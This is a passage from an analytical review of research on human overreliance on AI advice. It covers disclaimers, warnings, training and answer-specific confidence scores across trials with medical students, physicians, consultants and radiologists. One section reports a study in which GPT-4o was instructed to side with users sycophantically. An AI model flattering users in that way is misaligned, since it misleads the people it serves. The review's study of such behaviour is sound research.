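Careless work is also more likely to expose AI use. Deloitte's use was discovered because it cited books that do not exist. A consultant who used the same tools but checked every source would probably never have been found out, and so would have had less reason to disclose. Voluntary disclosure therefore penalises careful users who are honest, while careless ones may say nothing until someone catches an error. Schilke and Reimann similarly argue that when rules require disclosure, the loss of trust can encourage people to hide their AI use and can harm those who comply, even when their work is just as good.

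A mandatory rule with penalties would give professionals more reason to disclose AI use, but enforcing it requires some way to detect that use other than waiting for mistakes. Deloitte already had an internal rule, and its staff didn't follow it. If everyone complied, the stigma might fade, although Schilke and Reimann write in an article for the University of Arizona that it is unclear whether this will happen. Disclosure would also become less informative, because a line about AI that appears in nearly every report doesn't distinguish one report from another, and readers would likely stop noticing it.

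Clients could ask for evidence of checking instead, much as some courts ask lawyers to certify their citations. The department's spreadsheet is a reasonable model. It recorded a finding for each citation and linked to any source staff had found. If the contract had required Deloitte to submit a similar file with its final report, someone would have had to search for Crawford's two books before July. Professionals have little reputational reason to volunteer this work, because in the Arizona experiments trust fell even when people who disclosed using AI added that a human had reviewed its output.

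## Warnings and training tested on medical students, physicians and consultants

Research on fund advertisements and conflicts of interest can only suggest how professionals would respond to a warning about AI. Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested ChatGPT's warning on medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. Other researchers have studied people with AI training, which takes far more effort than adding a line of text and should have a larger effect. None of these trials involved practising lawyers or financiers; the closest participants were management consultants in one experiment.

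### ChatGPT's warning in front of 186 students

Kiyak and colleagues asked 186 fourth-year medical students to read three short patient cases and choose between two diagnoses for each. They made each case ambiguous by including signs of both diagnoses. After choosing, each student saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other diagnosis. One randomly assigned group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Everyone could then change their answer.

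Students switched to the other diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The odds ratio for switching was 1.09 (95% interval 0.46 to 2.59), where 1 would mean no difference between the groups.

They explain this result as a "behavioural floor", meaning that the students already gave ChatGPT so little credibility that a warning could hardly reduce it further. As evidence, they report an average weight of advice of 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research on advice-taking.

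The warning may have had a small effect on how students engaged with the advice. Among those who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of the warned group wrote down why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of the other group. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). If it is real, the warning made some students think harder about an answer they were going to keep anyway. But they may only have been justifying their choice, which is closer to confirmation bias than to checking the answer.

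### A wide interval and no right answers

The word "fail" in the paper's title is stronger than the results justify. With a starting switching rate of 15.3%, the interval includes any effect from roughly halving the rate (to about 8%) to doubling it (to about 32%). Either of those effects would matter to a hospital. The students were also a poor test of whether a warning curbs overreliance, because they rejected most of the advice. Trials on the general public are a better test because people in them follow the AI more readily.

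A larger trial of the same design would still not have measured calibration. Because the researchers made the cases ambiguous on purpose, a student's decision to switch or not was evidence of neither overreliance nor good judgment. The trial therefore could not detect whether the warning helped students reject bad advice and accept good advice.

The comparison group had probably seen warnings too. ChatGPT displays nearly the same warning in its ordinary interface, so students who used it would have seen it many times before. For them, the trial measured the effect of one more exposure, and habituation could explain the result just as well as a credibility floor.

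The weight of advice suits numerical estimates, so it is less informative here than it looks. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets, found that people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Kiyak and colleagues' students could only keep or switch their answers, so each decision apparently counted as 0 or 1 and the average is essentially the share who switched. The reported standard deviation, 0.36, is what such data would produce.

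Suppose a student is 80% sure of the first diagnosis and moves 30% of the way towards ChatGPT's view. The student is now 56% sure, keeps the diagnosis and scores 0. So 0.15 may understate how much the students listened to ChatGPT. However, many of them should have been close to 50:50 on cases this ambiguous, and a small push would then have changed their answer. The students probably did discount ChatGPT's view somewhat, but the comparison with 0.30 makes this look more unusual than it was.

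### Students who followed false explanations

Solan (2026), in *Study*, describes a trial in which false AI explanations misled medical students. Da Teng and colleagues gave 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to 111 students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. Students got 21% right with no explanation, 23% with correct AI-generated explanations, and 9% with plausible but false ones. Each false explanation promoted a particular wrong option. Students who saw these explanations chose that option about 64% of the time, compared with about 20% for students who saw no explanation.

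Both kinds of explanation raised students' confidence by about the same amount, from 1.42 on a three-point scale to 1.90 with correct explanations and 1.92 with false ones. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those who saw false ones were about equally confident either way, so they could no longer use their confidence to judge which answers to check.

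The questions were probably too hard for these students, because 21% is about what they would score by guessing among five options. The small benefit from correct explanations is also odd. Students who follow convincing false explanations should also follow convincing true ones, unless the true ones pointed less clearly to an answer. The size of the effect is uncertain because the journal released the paper before editing it and the false explanations were entirely wrong by design, but it is much more believable that students with little knowledge of their own are easy to mislead.

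Teaching students about AI's limits first may not be enough to keep it from misleading them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy didn't change, so they noticed its influence but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate. Every student heard the lecture, so the exercise doesn't show whether the lecture prevented further errors.

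### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

The physicians in a trial in Pakistan had much more preparation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the usual medical resources. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

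Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group. If those averages cover all six cases and the flawed advice lowered accuracy only in the three cases it concerned, accuracy in those three fell by about 29 points. The effect on doctors who read the flawed advice was probably larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

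Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the result can't show whether training helps, though it is often taken as evidence that training doesn't work. Without an untrained group, we don't know whether the flawed advice would have lowered other doctors' scores by 14 points or 30. The trial does establish that the advice still had a large effect after 20 hours of instruction, some of it on exactly this problem. Similarly, the Delaware lawyer who helped lead his firm's AI training still filed false legal propositions.

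The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice is worse than none. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial in Pakistan that had such a group. Of the 58 LLM-trained doctors who completed it, those with a language model averaged 71.4% and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%. The two trials had different participants and perhaps different cases, so they can only be compared loosely. Even so, doctors in the later trial whose AI was wrong in half the cases scored 73.3%, far above the 42.6% for doctors without AI in the earlier one.

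In that earlier trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they would have done better by deferring to it more. A course that taught doctors only to doubt the model could therefore lower their scores, even if it prevented some errors.

Training may not explain why the doctors in Pakistan gained so much more than those in an American trial that Sánchez reviews. In the American trial, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors in Pakistan started from 42.6%, so they had much more room to improve. To measure what a course adds, researchers would have to assign some doctors to take it and others not, then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong advice.

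*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a newer trial that added help at the moment of decision. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that were wrong in three of six cases. Those who also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of its answer in each case scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't. The researchers showed both cues together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

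### Consultants and a short course on prompting

Some training may make overreliance worse. The evidence comes from an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 staff of the Boston Consulting Group. The researchers released their results in 2023 and published them in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard D3, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). Consultants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus instructional videos and documents on how to use it well.

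About half of the consultants developed and marketed a new shoe, a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 could do it well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of the subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss these details and reach the wrong conclusion.

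| Brand task | Right recommendation | Average time | Coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants who received the overview did worst. *ChatGPT can boost or tank employee performance* (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023) describes it as a simple 30-minute training on how to write prompts and on the tool's limitations. The consultancy said they did worst because the training made them overconfident in the chatbot's results. François Candelon, who led its research institute, called for fuller training on what the tool can't do.

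That explanation is plausible, and the overview group also finished fastest, which fits with less checking, although time doesn't measure confidence. On the shoe task, the overview slightly improved the quality of people's work. Teaching people to use a tool well may lead them to use it more, which would improve their work on tasks the tool does well and worsen it on others. But the 10.6-point gap between the two AI groups is only weakly significant (p = 0.08), so it is much less certain than the finding that both did worse than consultants without AI.

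The last column of the table shows that graders, who didn't know which recommendation was correct, found the AI-assisted ones more coherent and persuasive, even among the wrong answers. A partner who judged junior consultants' reports by how well they were argued would have been more impressed by the group that was wrong most often.

The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models might well detect the clues in the interviews. The brand case was a single task, chosen because the model failed at it, so the 14- and 24-point losses don't indicate how often AI misleads consultants. They show how people at an elite firm, with part of their bonuses at stake, responded to an error they were able to catch, as most of the consultants without AI had done.

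### How far experience protects radiologists

Many of the consultants were early in their careers, so more experience might have helped. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* with 27 radiologists, who read breast X-rays with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists gave each image a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide on the next step in care. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong on purpose.

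| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, beginners did almost as well as very experienced radiologists, so a hospital that observed them only under those conditions would see little difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, moderate experience helped little. Very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as beginners, but they were still wrong more often than they were right.

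Only five readers were in the very experienced group, which averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 difficult cases the radiologists would have got right without one.

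In a 2026 study by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. For cancers the tool failed to mark, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also looked at those images slightly less intently.

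False alarms did not cause similar harm. When the tool wrongly marked healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases, compared with 21% when they had worked alone. The tool displayed suspicion scores, and a low score on a mark may have reassured them, but the study wasn't designed to test that. Experienced readers can inspect a marked area and dismiss it, but they have no prompt to look again when the tool marks nothing.

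Experienced people might also lose skill if they rely on AI for long enough. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who examine the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. Without AI, their detection rate was 28.4% in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI aid and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients or the season may also have differed, so this is an early sign of lost skill rather than proof. A firm that relies on its senior staff to catch the AI's errors should still want to know whether they keep that ability.

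### Why some groups resisted and others followed

The medical students in the warning trial seem far more resistant than the consultants largely because the researchers measured different things. Kiyak and colleagues counted how often students changed their minds, while the consultants' figures are for correct answers. With GPT-4 alone, the consultants' accuracy fell by 14 points from 84.5%, so access to the AI misled at least one in six of those who would otherwise have been right, which is close to the rate at which the students switched. Among consultants who also received the overview, the share misled was at least 29%. Both shares are higher if GPT-4 also corrected some people who would have been wrong.

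The radiologists and Teng's students did follow wrong advice much more often, and the order of events probably explains part of the difference. Kiyak and colleagues' students had chosen a diagnosis before ChatGPT contradicted it, so accepting the advice meant giving up their own answer. The radiologists could see the suggestion before they settled on a rating, and Teng's students knew too little to have a firm opinion. Hayden and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well, because their students also recorded an answer first, yet accuracy changed for about half of them. But those students were reordering a list, which is a smaller change than switching from one of two diagnoses to the other.

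The AI's recent record also differed. The radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas ChatGPT disagreed with the medical students in all three of their cases, which may have made it seem contrary. Everyday use is more like the radiologists' experience, because when a tool is usually right, people come to trust it before they encounter its errors.

Kiyak and colleagues' explanation, low credibility, may apply to their students but not to doctors in general. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. Believing it came from an AI did not make them discount it much more, so reminding them of its source would probably not have protected them.

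No trial has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgment. But a lawyer looking for precedents has no first answer to defend and has often had a run of good results from the tool. That position is more like the radiologists' than the 186 students', so a law firm shouldn't expect its staff to reject 85% of the advice they get.

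## A general disclaimer tested on reasoning and estimation questions

Bo and colleagues tested a general disclaimer on questions that had right answers, unlike the medical students' ambiguous cases, and with advice that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The disclaimer improved appropriate reliance on one of their two tasks, a rare favourable result for a message that is the same on every answer.

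### Logic questions and jars of beans

The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant answered four questions. Two were five-option questions from the logical reasoning section of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They required close reading of a short passage but no legal knowledge. For the other two, participants estimated the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar (403) and jellybeans in another (856).

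After giving a first answer, participants saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared right and wrong advice for each LSAT question, and five estimates for each jar, from far too low to far too high. They chose at random which advice each person saw. Wrong advice about a jar could still help, as when someone had guessed 200 chickpeas and saw an estimate of 300, which was closer to the true count.

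One group saw plain advice, which was a recommendation with a short explanation. A second group saw the same text followed by a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem because the chatbot might not know their full context. A third group saw the advice with red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The fourth group saw the argument or calculation without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

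On the LSAT questions, participants got 36.0% right on their own, compared with 20% for guessing, and 46.1% after seeing the AI's advice. They would have scored 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it, so they achieved less than two-fifths of the possible gain. On the jars, their average error was 45.7% of the true count before the advice and 47.0% after it. Always choosing the closer of their own estimate and the AI's would have cut the error to 29.0%.

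| Version of the advice | LSAT: helpful advice accepted | LSAT: unhelpful advice accepted | LSAT: appropriate reliance ratio | Jars: appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 1.01 |

For the jars, "accepted" in the table means that people moved their estimates more than halfway towards the advice. The researchers also tried a looser definition (any movement at all) and a stricter one (moving essentially all the way).

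### How strong the favourable result is

People who saw the disclaimer with their LSAT advice accepted less of the unhelpful advice and slightly more of the helpful advice. Their ratio of 1.62 was significantly higher than the 1.17 for plain advice (p = .04). Highlighting and implicit answers also led people to reject more of the unhelpful advice, but those groups accepted less of the helpful advice too, and neither group's ratio differed significantly from the ratio for plain advice.

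A p-value of .04 is weak support here. The researchers compared the ratio for each of three interventions, once on the LSAT and under three definitions of acceptance on the jars, and only this one of the twelve comparisons was significant. As preregistered, they made no correction for multiple tests, and they acknowledge that a correction could change the result. Even a simple correction for the three LSAT comparisons alone would require a p-value below about .017. The tests also appear to be one-sided, because the paper reports p = .5 for two identical rates, where a two-sided test would give about 1. A two-sided test would roughly double the .04.

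Final accuracy on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly between any intervention and plain advice, even though the disclaimer led to better reliance decisions. One reason is that a person who resists switching from one wrong answer to another improves the reliance ratio without getting the question right. Based on the paper's averages, the better decisions would have produced fewer than ten extra right answers out of about 200 in the disclaimer group. That gain, less than five percentage points, is too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

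On the jar estimation questions, the disclaimer seems mainly to have made people more cautious. It lowered the weight they gave the advice (p = .03). The share who fully adopted helpful estimates fell from 47% to 39%, and the share who fully adopted unhelpful ones fell from 32% to 21%. Only the second drop was statistically significant, and the ratio did not improve significantly under any of the three definitions.

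The confidence results are also mixed. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before and after seeing the advice. On the LSAT questions, across all four groups, confidence rose more when participants had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the AI than when they had made the right one (p = .02). The disclaimer group did better when its members switched to the AI's answer, as their confidence rose less if the advice was bad than if it was good (p = .04). No other group showed this pattern, and it did not appear on the jar questions.

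### How an unchanging message could improve discrimination

Since a general disclaimer can't show which answers are wrong, it can improve discrimination only by prompting people to check.

Suppose a user checks 20% of an AI's answers and accepts the rest. Among the answers they check, they reject 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reject 10% of the right ones. Overall, they accept 98% of right answers and 88% of wrong ones. If a disclaimer persuades them to check half of all answers, they accept 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and the appropriate reliance ratio rises from 1.1 to about 1.4. Now suppose another user can't spot errors and rejects 30% of the answers they check, whether right or wrong. After seeing the disclaimer, this user would reject more answers but be no better at choosing which to reject.

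This may explain why the disclaimer worked better on the LSAT questions than on the bean estimates. An LSAT passage contains everything needed to test the AI's argument, so someone who rereads it has a reasonable chance of finding the flaw. Some of the beans in the photograph are hidden, so people can't check the AI's estimate by counting them.

The timing data give less support to the idea that the disclaimer prompted more checking. Relative to the time they took on their first answers, people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who saw plain advice, while the highlighting and implicit-answer groups took longer. Any extra checking must therefore have been quick. Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of going along with the AI, but they did not record what people did between reading the advice and answering.

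Checking AI output often takes professionals more work than it took the experiment's participants. The participants could not consult outside sources, so for them "verify" meant rereading a paragraph on the same screen. To verify a case citation, a lawyer has to leave the chatbot, open a database and read the opinion. A reminder that gets people to reread a paragraph may not be enough to get them to look up a case.

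### Why the effect may wear off

Each participant in the disclaimer group saw the message four times in a session that typically lasted ten minutes. A law firm associate who uses a chatbot every day might see it thousands of times a year. Bo and colleagues compare the risk that users will start ignoring the disclaimer to alarm fatigue in hospitals, where staff stop responding to monitors that sound too often without cause. They expect disclaimers to work best for new or occasional users, and suggest varying the message or showing it only when errors are especially likely.

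Habituation is partly a reasonable response to experience. If a tool is right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 checks find nothing wrong, and a busy user learns that checking is rarely worth the time. In the example above, a user who slips back from checking half the answers to checking 20% again accepts 88% of the wrong ones. Better models could speed up habituation, since a disclaimer on every answer is more often a false alarm when errors are rarer.

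These trials were too short to show how quickly the effect fades, and asking users whether they still notice a warning is not a reliable way to find out. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed policy issues with chatbots. Of the participants who had seen no AI label, 29.5% said afterwards that they had seen one. People may report a familiar label because they expect it to be there.

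### A chatbot tutor that gave bad advice

A classroom trial with marks at stake gives some further support for disclaimers. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave students in a Canadian university's database course a tutor built on GPT-4. In spring 2024, 199 students answered a difficult question on their own and could then revise their answers with the tutor's help. For about half of them, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to double-check, worded slightly differently each time.

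The tutor handled the question badly, and students lost marks on average by consulting it. Those who saw the disclaimers lost 0.05 of a mark out of 1, and the others lost 0.14. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = .06). Students who saw the disclaimers also changed fewer of their selections, 1.04 against 1.26, but that could easily be chance (p = .19). They wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22. This was the clearest result (p = .03), and it might mean that they questioned the tutor more carefully.

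The paper's conclusion that disclaimers improved students' performance is therefore too strong. The trial also could not test whether students relied on the tutor appropriately, because its advice on this question was mostly poor. Students who saw the disclaimer could have lost fewer marks simply because they were more cautious about all of the tutor's advice, good or bad.

Students' confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale, even as their marks fell. None of them mentioned the disclaimer when the researchers asked for comments on the tutor. Many wanted help checking the tutor's answers, such as textbook references or a confidence percentage for each answer. One wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's responsibility and "not on me".

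### Lower trust with little change in influence

Short disclaimers might fail because they don't explain what can go wrong. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) compared ChatGPT's standard warning with a much more detailed one. They had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. After reading it, participants rated how much they agreed with statements based on the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated information in general.

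In the first experiment, with 603 people, one group began by reading a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and produce false claims. The passage lowered trust in AI-generated information, but the article they read next influenced them about as much as it influenced readers who hadn't seen the passage. The standard warning, shown after the article, did not significantly change trust or influence. For both warnings, the data on influence were almost six times more likely if the warning had no effect than if it had one.

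The researchers suspected that people who had become more sceptical still didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in the argument. In a second experiment, with 620 people, the article contained invented experts and statistics. Some participants then read a 77-word correction, which said that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence, but only the group that got both a longer AI warning beforehand and the correction afterwards was statistically indistinguishable from people who had never read the misleading arguments.

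The second experiment doesn't clearly show that warnings fail and corrections work. The longer warning alone had an estimated effect of 0.25 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = .071), and the correction had an estimated effect of 0.36. The two effects did not differ significantly. Participants also rated their agreement with a contested economic theory, which is a different task from deciding whether to use a particular invented statistic. A correction requires someone to have already found the error, and nobody has done that when a financial analyst receives a new answer from a chatbot.

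Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found a similar pattern. In their study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it less and see it as less objective. But these warnings did not significantly reduce people's belief that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to apologise or put things right.

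The difference between the warning's effects on perception and on influence may be smaller than the title suggests. The most detailed warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, which was not. The interval for the second estimate reached 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting, so a modest benefit remains possible. The evidence that the warning made no difference to people's willingness to repair the relationship is stronger, because that interval excluded any benefit as large as 0.15.

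Disclosing a specific motive may do more than a general disclaimer. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive, but in the investment experiment described earlier, disclosing a bank's interest in promoting a fund did not make its chatbot less influential. Even where such disclosure works, it would not apply to most invented citations, which have no motive behind them.

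### Can a disclaimer make AI seem more honest?

Some researchers worry that a disclaimer can raise trust, because admitting a weakness makes the system seem honest. A result in *Always Check Important Information!* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) seems to fit this concern. In the third of three experiments on how people judge AI-generated texts about science, a basic disclaimer had no effect, but one describing AI's limitations led people to rate the text as more credible.

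Honesty is only one possible reason for the increase in credibility, because a disclaimer that described only AI's strengths also raised it in that experiment. Perhaps any explanation of how the system works makes the text seem more trustworthy. The effect was also an exception. *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (Henestrosa, 2025), a dissertation that includes these experiments, concludes that information about AI's strengths or limitations hardly influences how people judge its texts.

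An answer's style may affect trust more than a disclaimer does. In *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*, Luise Metzger and colleagues (2024) warned some participants beforehand that a chatbot might be inaccurate, and varied whether it wrote in an authoritative style. The warning did not change trust, but the authoritative style raised it, and people who trusted the chatbot more were more persuaded by it. This is a problem for products that pair a small disclaimer with confident prose.

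*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) claims in its subtitle that AI disclaimers "Create Overconfidence in High-Stakes Decisions". In the study, 52 people each read about ten short paragraphs of general information about finance, medicine and AI. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, a disclaimer in small or bold type at the end, or one in a banner at the top. For each paragraph, participants rated how much they trusted the information, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

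These ratings can't show overconfidence because participants made no decisions and the study did not compare their confidence with the accuracy of the paragraphs. A high trust rating might have been justified. The idea that disclaimers seem honest comes from open-ended comments, including one from a respondent who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. Such comments justify an experiment, but they don't show how common the reaction is or whether it leads anyone to follow bad advice.

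A more basic problem is that the ratings of the disclaimer's influence probably measured something else, such as a general sense of having been careful. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave an average of 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer. The averages for the three visible disclaimers ranged from 3.23 to 3.40, and placement had no significant effect. Todkar also sees signs of "banner blindness" in the AI paragraphs, where the top banner scored 3.11 and no disclaimer scored 3.12, but a difference of 0.01 on this scale is not evidence that people had stopped noticing banners.

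### What the 2026 review concludes

General disclaimers are popular partly because an organisation can add one without changing its model or checking any answers. They offer limited legal protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. Blanchard and colleagues add that organisations that use disclaimers usually also advertise their tools as reliable, which can undo any scepticism the disclaimers create.

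Their review concludes that general warnings have "the weakest and most mixed effects" of the interventions they examined. They consider more targeted information, such as descriptions of where a system tends to fail, more promising, though the evidence for it is still limited. The research on general warnings is mixed, but it is harder to establish that their effects are the weakest, because the review relies heavily on the medical students' trial, which was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction, and on Spearing and colleagues, who measured beliefs about economics.

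The review is also partly wrong about Bo and colleagues' experiment. It correctly reports that all three interventions reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. But it also calls the experiment the most direct evidence so far that "warnings change awareness more readily than behavior". The experiment did not measure whether people became more aware that an answer might be wrong, and the review's table lists it as examining only reliance.

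The closest measure of awareness was a set of ratings at the end, and these suggest the disclaimer did not raise it. People who saw the disclaimer did not rate ChatGPT's advice as significantly less accurate than people who saw the advice without it, yet they were better at choosing when to follow it on the LSAT questions. If that result holds up, the disclaimer changed what people did without much changing what they thought of the AI. Spearing and colleagues found the reverse with their longer warning.

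## Signals of uncertainty that vary from answer to answer

A general disclaimer may persuade people to check more often, but it can't help them choose which answers to check. Suppose a lawyer has 100 AI answers, 20 of them wrong, and time to check 30. If every answer carries the same disclaimer and the wrong ones look as convincing as the rest, she can expect to find about 6 errors. If the tool instead marks 30 answers as doubtful, and 15 of those are wrong, she can find 15 errors by checking the marked answers.

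A bad signal can leave her worse off than no signal. If the 30 marked answers include only 3 of the 20 errors, checking them finds fewer errors than checking 30 at random would, and she may feel safe using the other 70, which contain the remaining 17. How much an answer-specific signal helps therefore depends on how well the developer can estimate the chance that an answer is wrong.

### Where a confidence estimate comes from

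*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) divides methods for estimating a model's uncertainty into three groups: reading the model's probabilities, comparing repeated answers, and asking the model how confident it is.

On a multiple-choice question, a developer can take the model's probabilities for the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 100%. If A has a probability of 0.36 and the four letters together have 0.72, the model's confidence in A is 50%. Open questions are harder, because a low probability may mean only that there are several ways to phrase the same answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, dealt with this by showing GPT-4o a trivia question together with the answer it had already given, and asking whether that answer was true or false. They then rescaled the probabilities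 of those two words:

confidence = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false))

Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten attempts name the same case, the confidence is 70%. DeepSeek-V3, which gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, would have scored low. But a model that makes the same mistake every time would score high. Each extra attempt also costs money. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used four attempts per question by default and 32 for a set of competition mathematics problems.

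Asking the model how sure it is takes the least effort and works with any chatbot, but the confidence it states is often too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models asked for a percentage gave close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), changing the prompt does not consistently remove overconfidence, though combining stated confidence with repeated answers can help. The language of the question also affects how well stated confidence matches accuracy. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), seven models answered exam questions in African languages, and their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 56 percentage points, compared with 43 for confidence based on word probabilities. In English the two methods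 did about equally well.

None of the three methods is reliably the best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes earlier studies that rank them differently, and shows that the ranking can change depending on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same. A law firm therefore needs to see how a tool's confidence scores performed on questions like its own, because knowing the method behind the scores isn't enough to judge them.

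### Checking the estimates with a calibration table

To test confidence scores, a developer collects questions with known answers, sorts the tool's answers into bands by confidence, and counts how many in each band are right. Here is an invented example with 200 legal questions:

| Average confidence in the band | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 5 |
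| 75% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 10 |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 |

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

(40 × 5 + 60 × 10 + 100 × 15) / 200 = 11.5 points

The developer can reduce this error without changing the model by displaying 50%, 65% and 80% instead of 55%, 75% and 95%. This works only if new questions resemble those in the test and the test is large enough. With only 40 answers in the lowest band, chance alone could shift that band's measured accuracy by 15 points.

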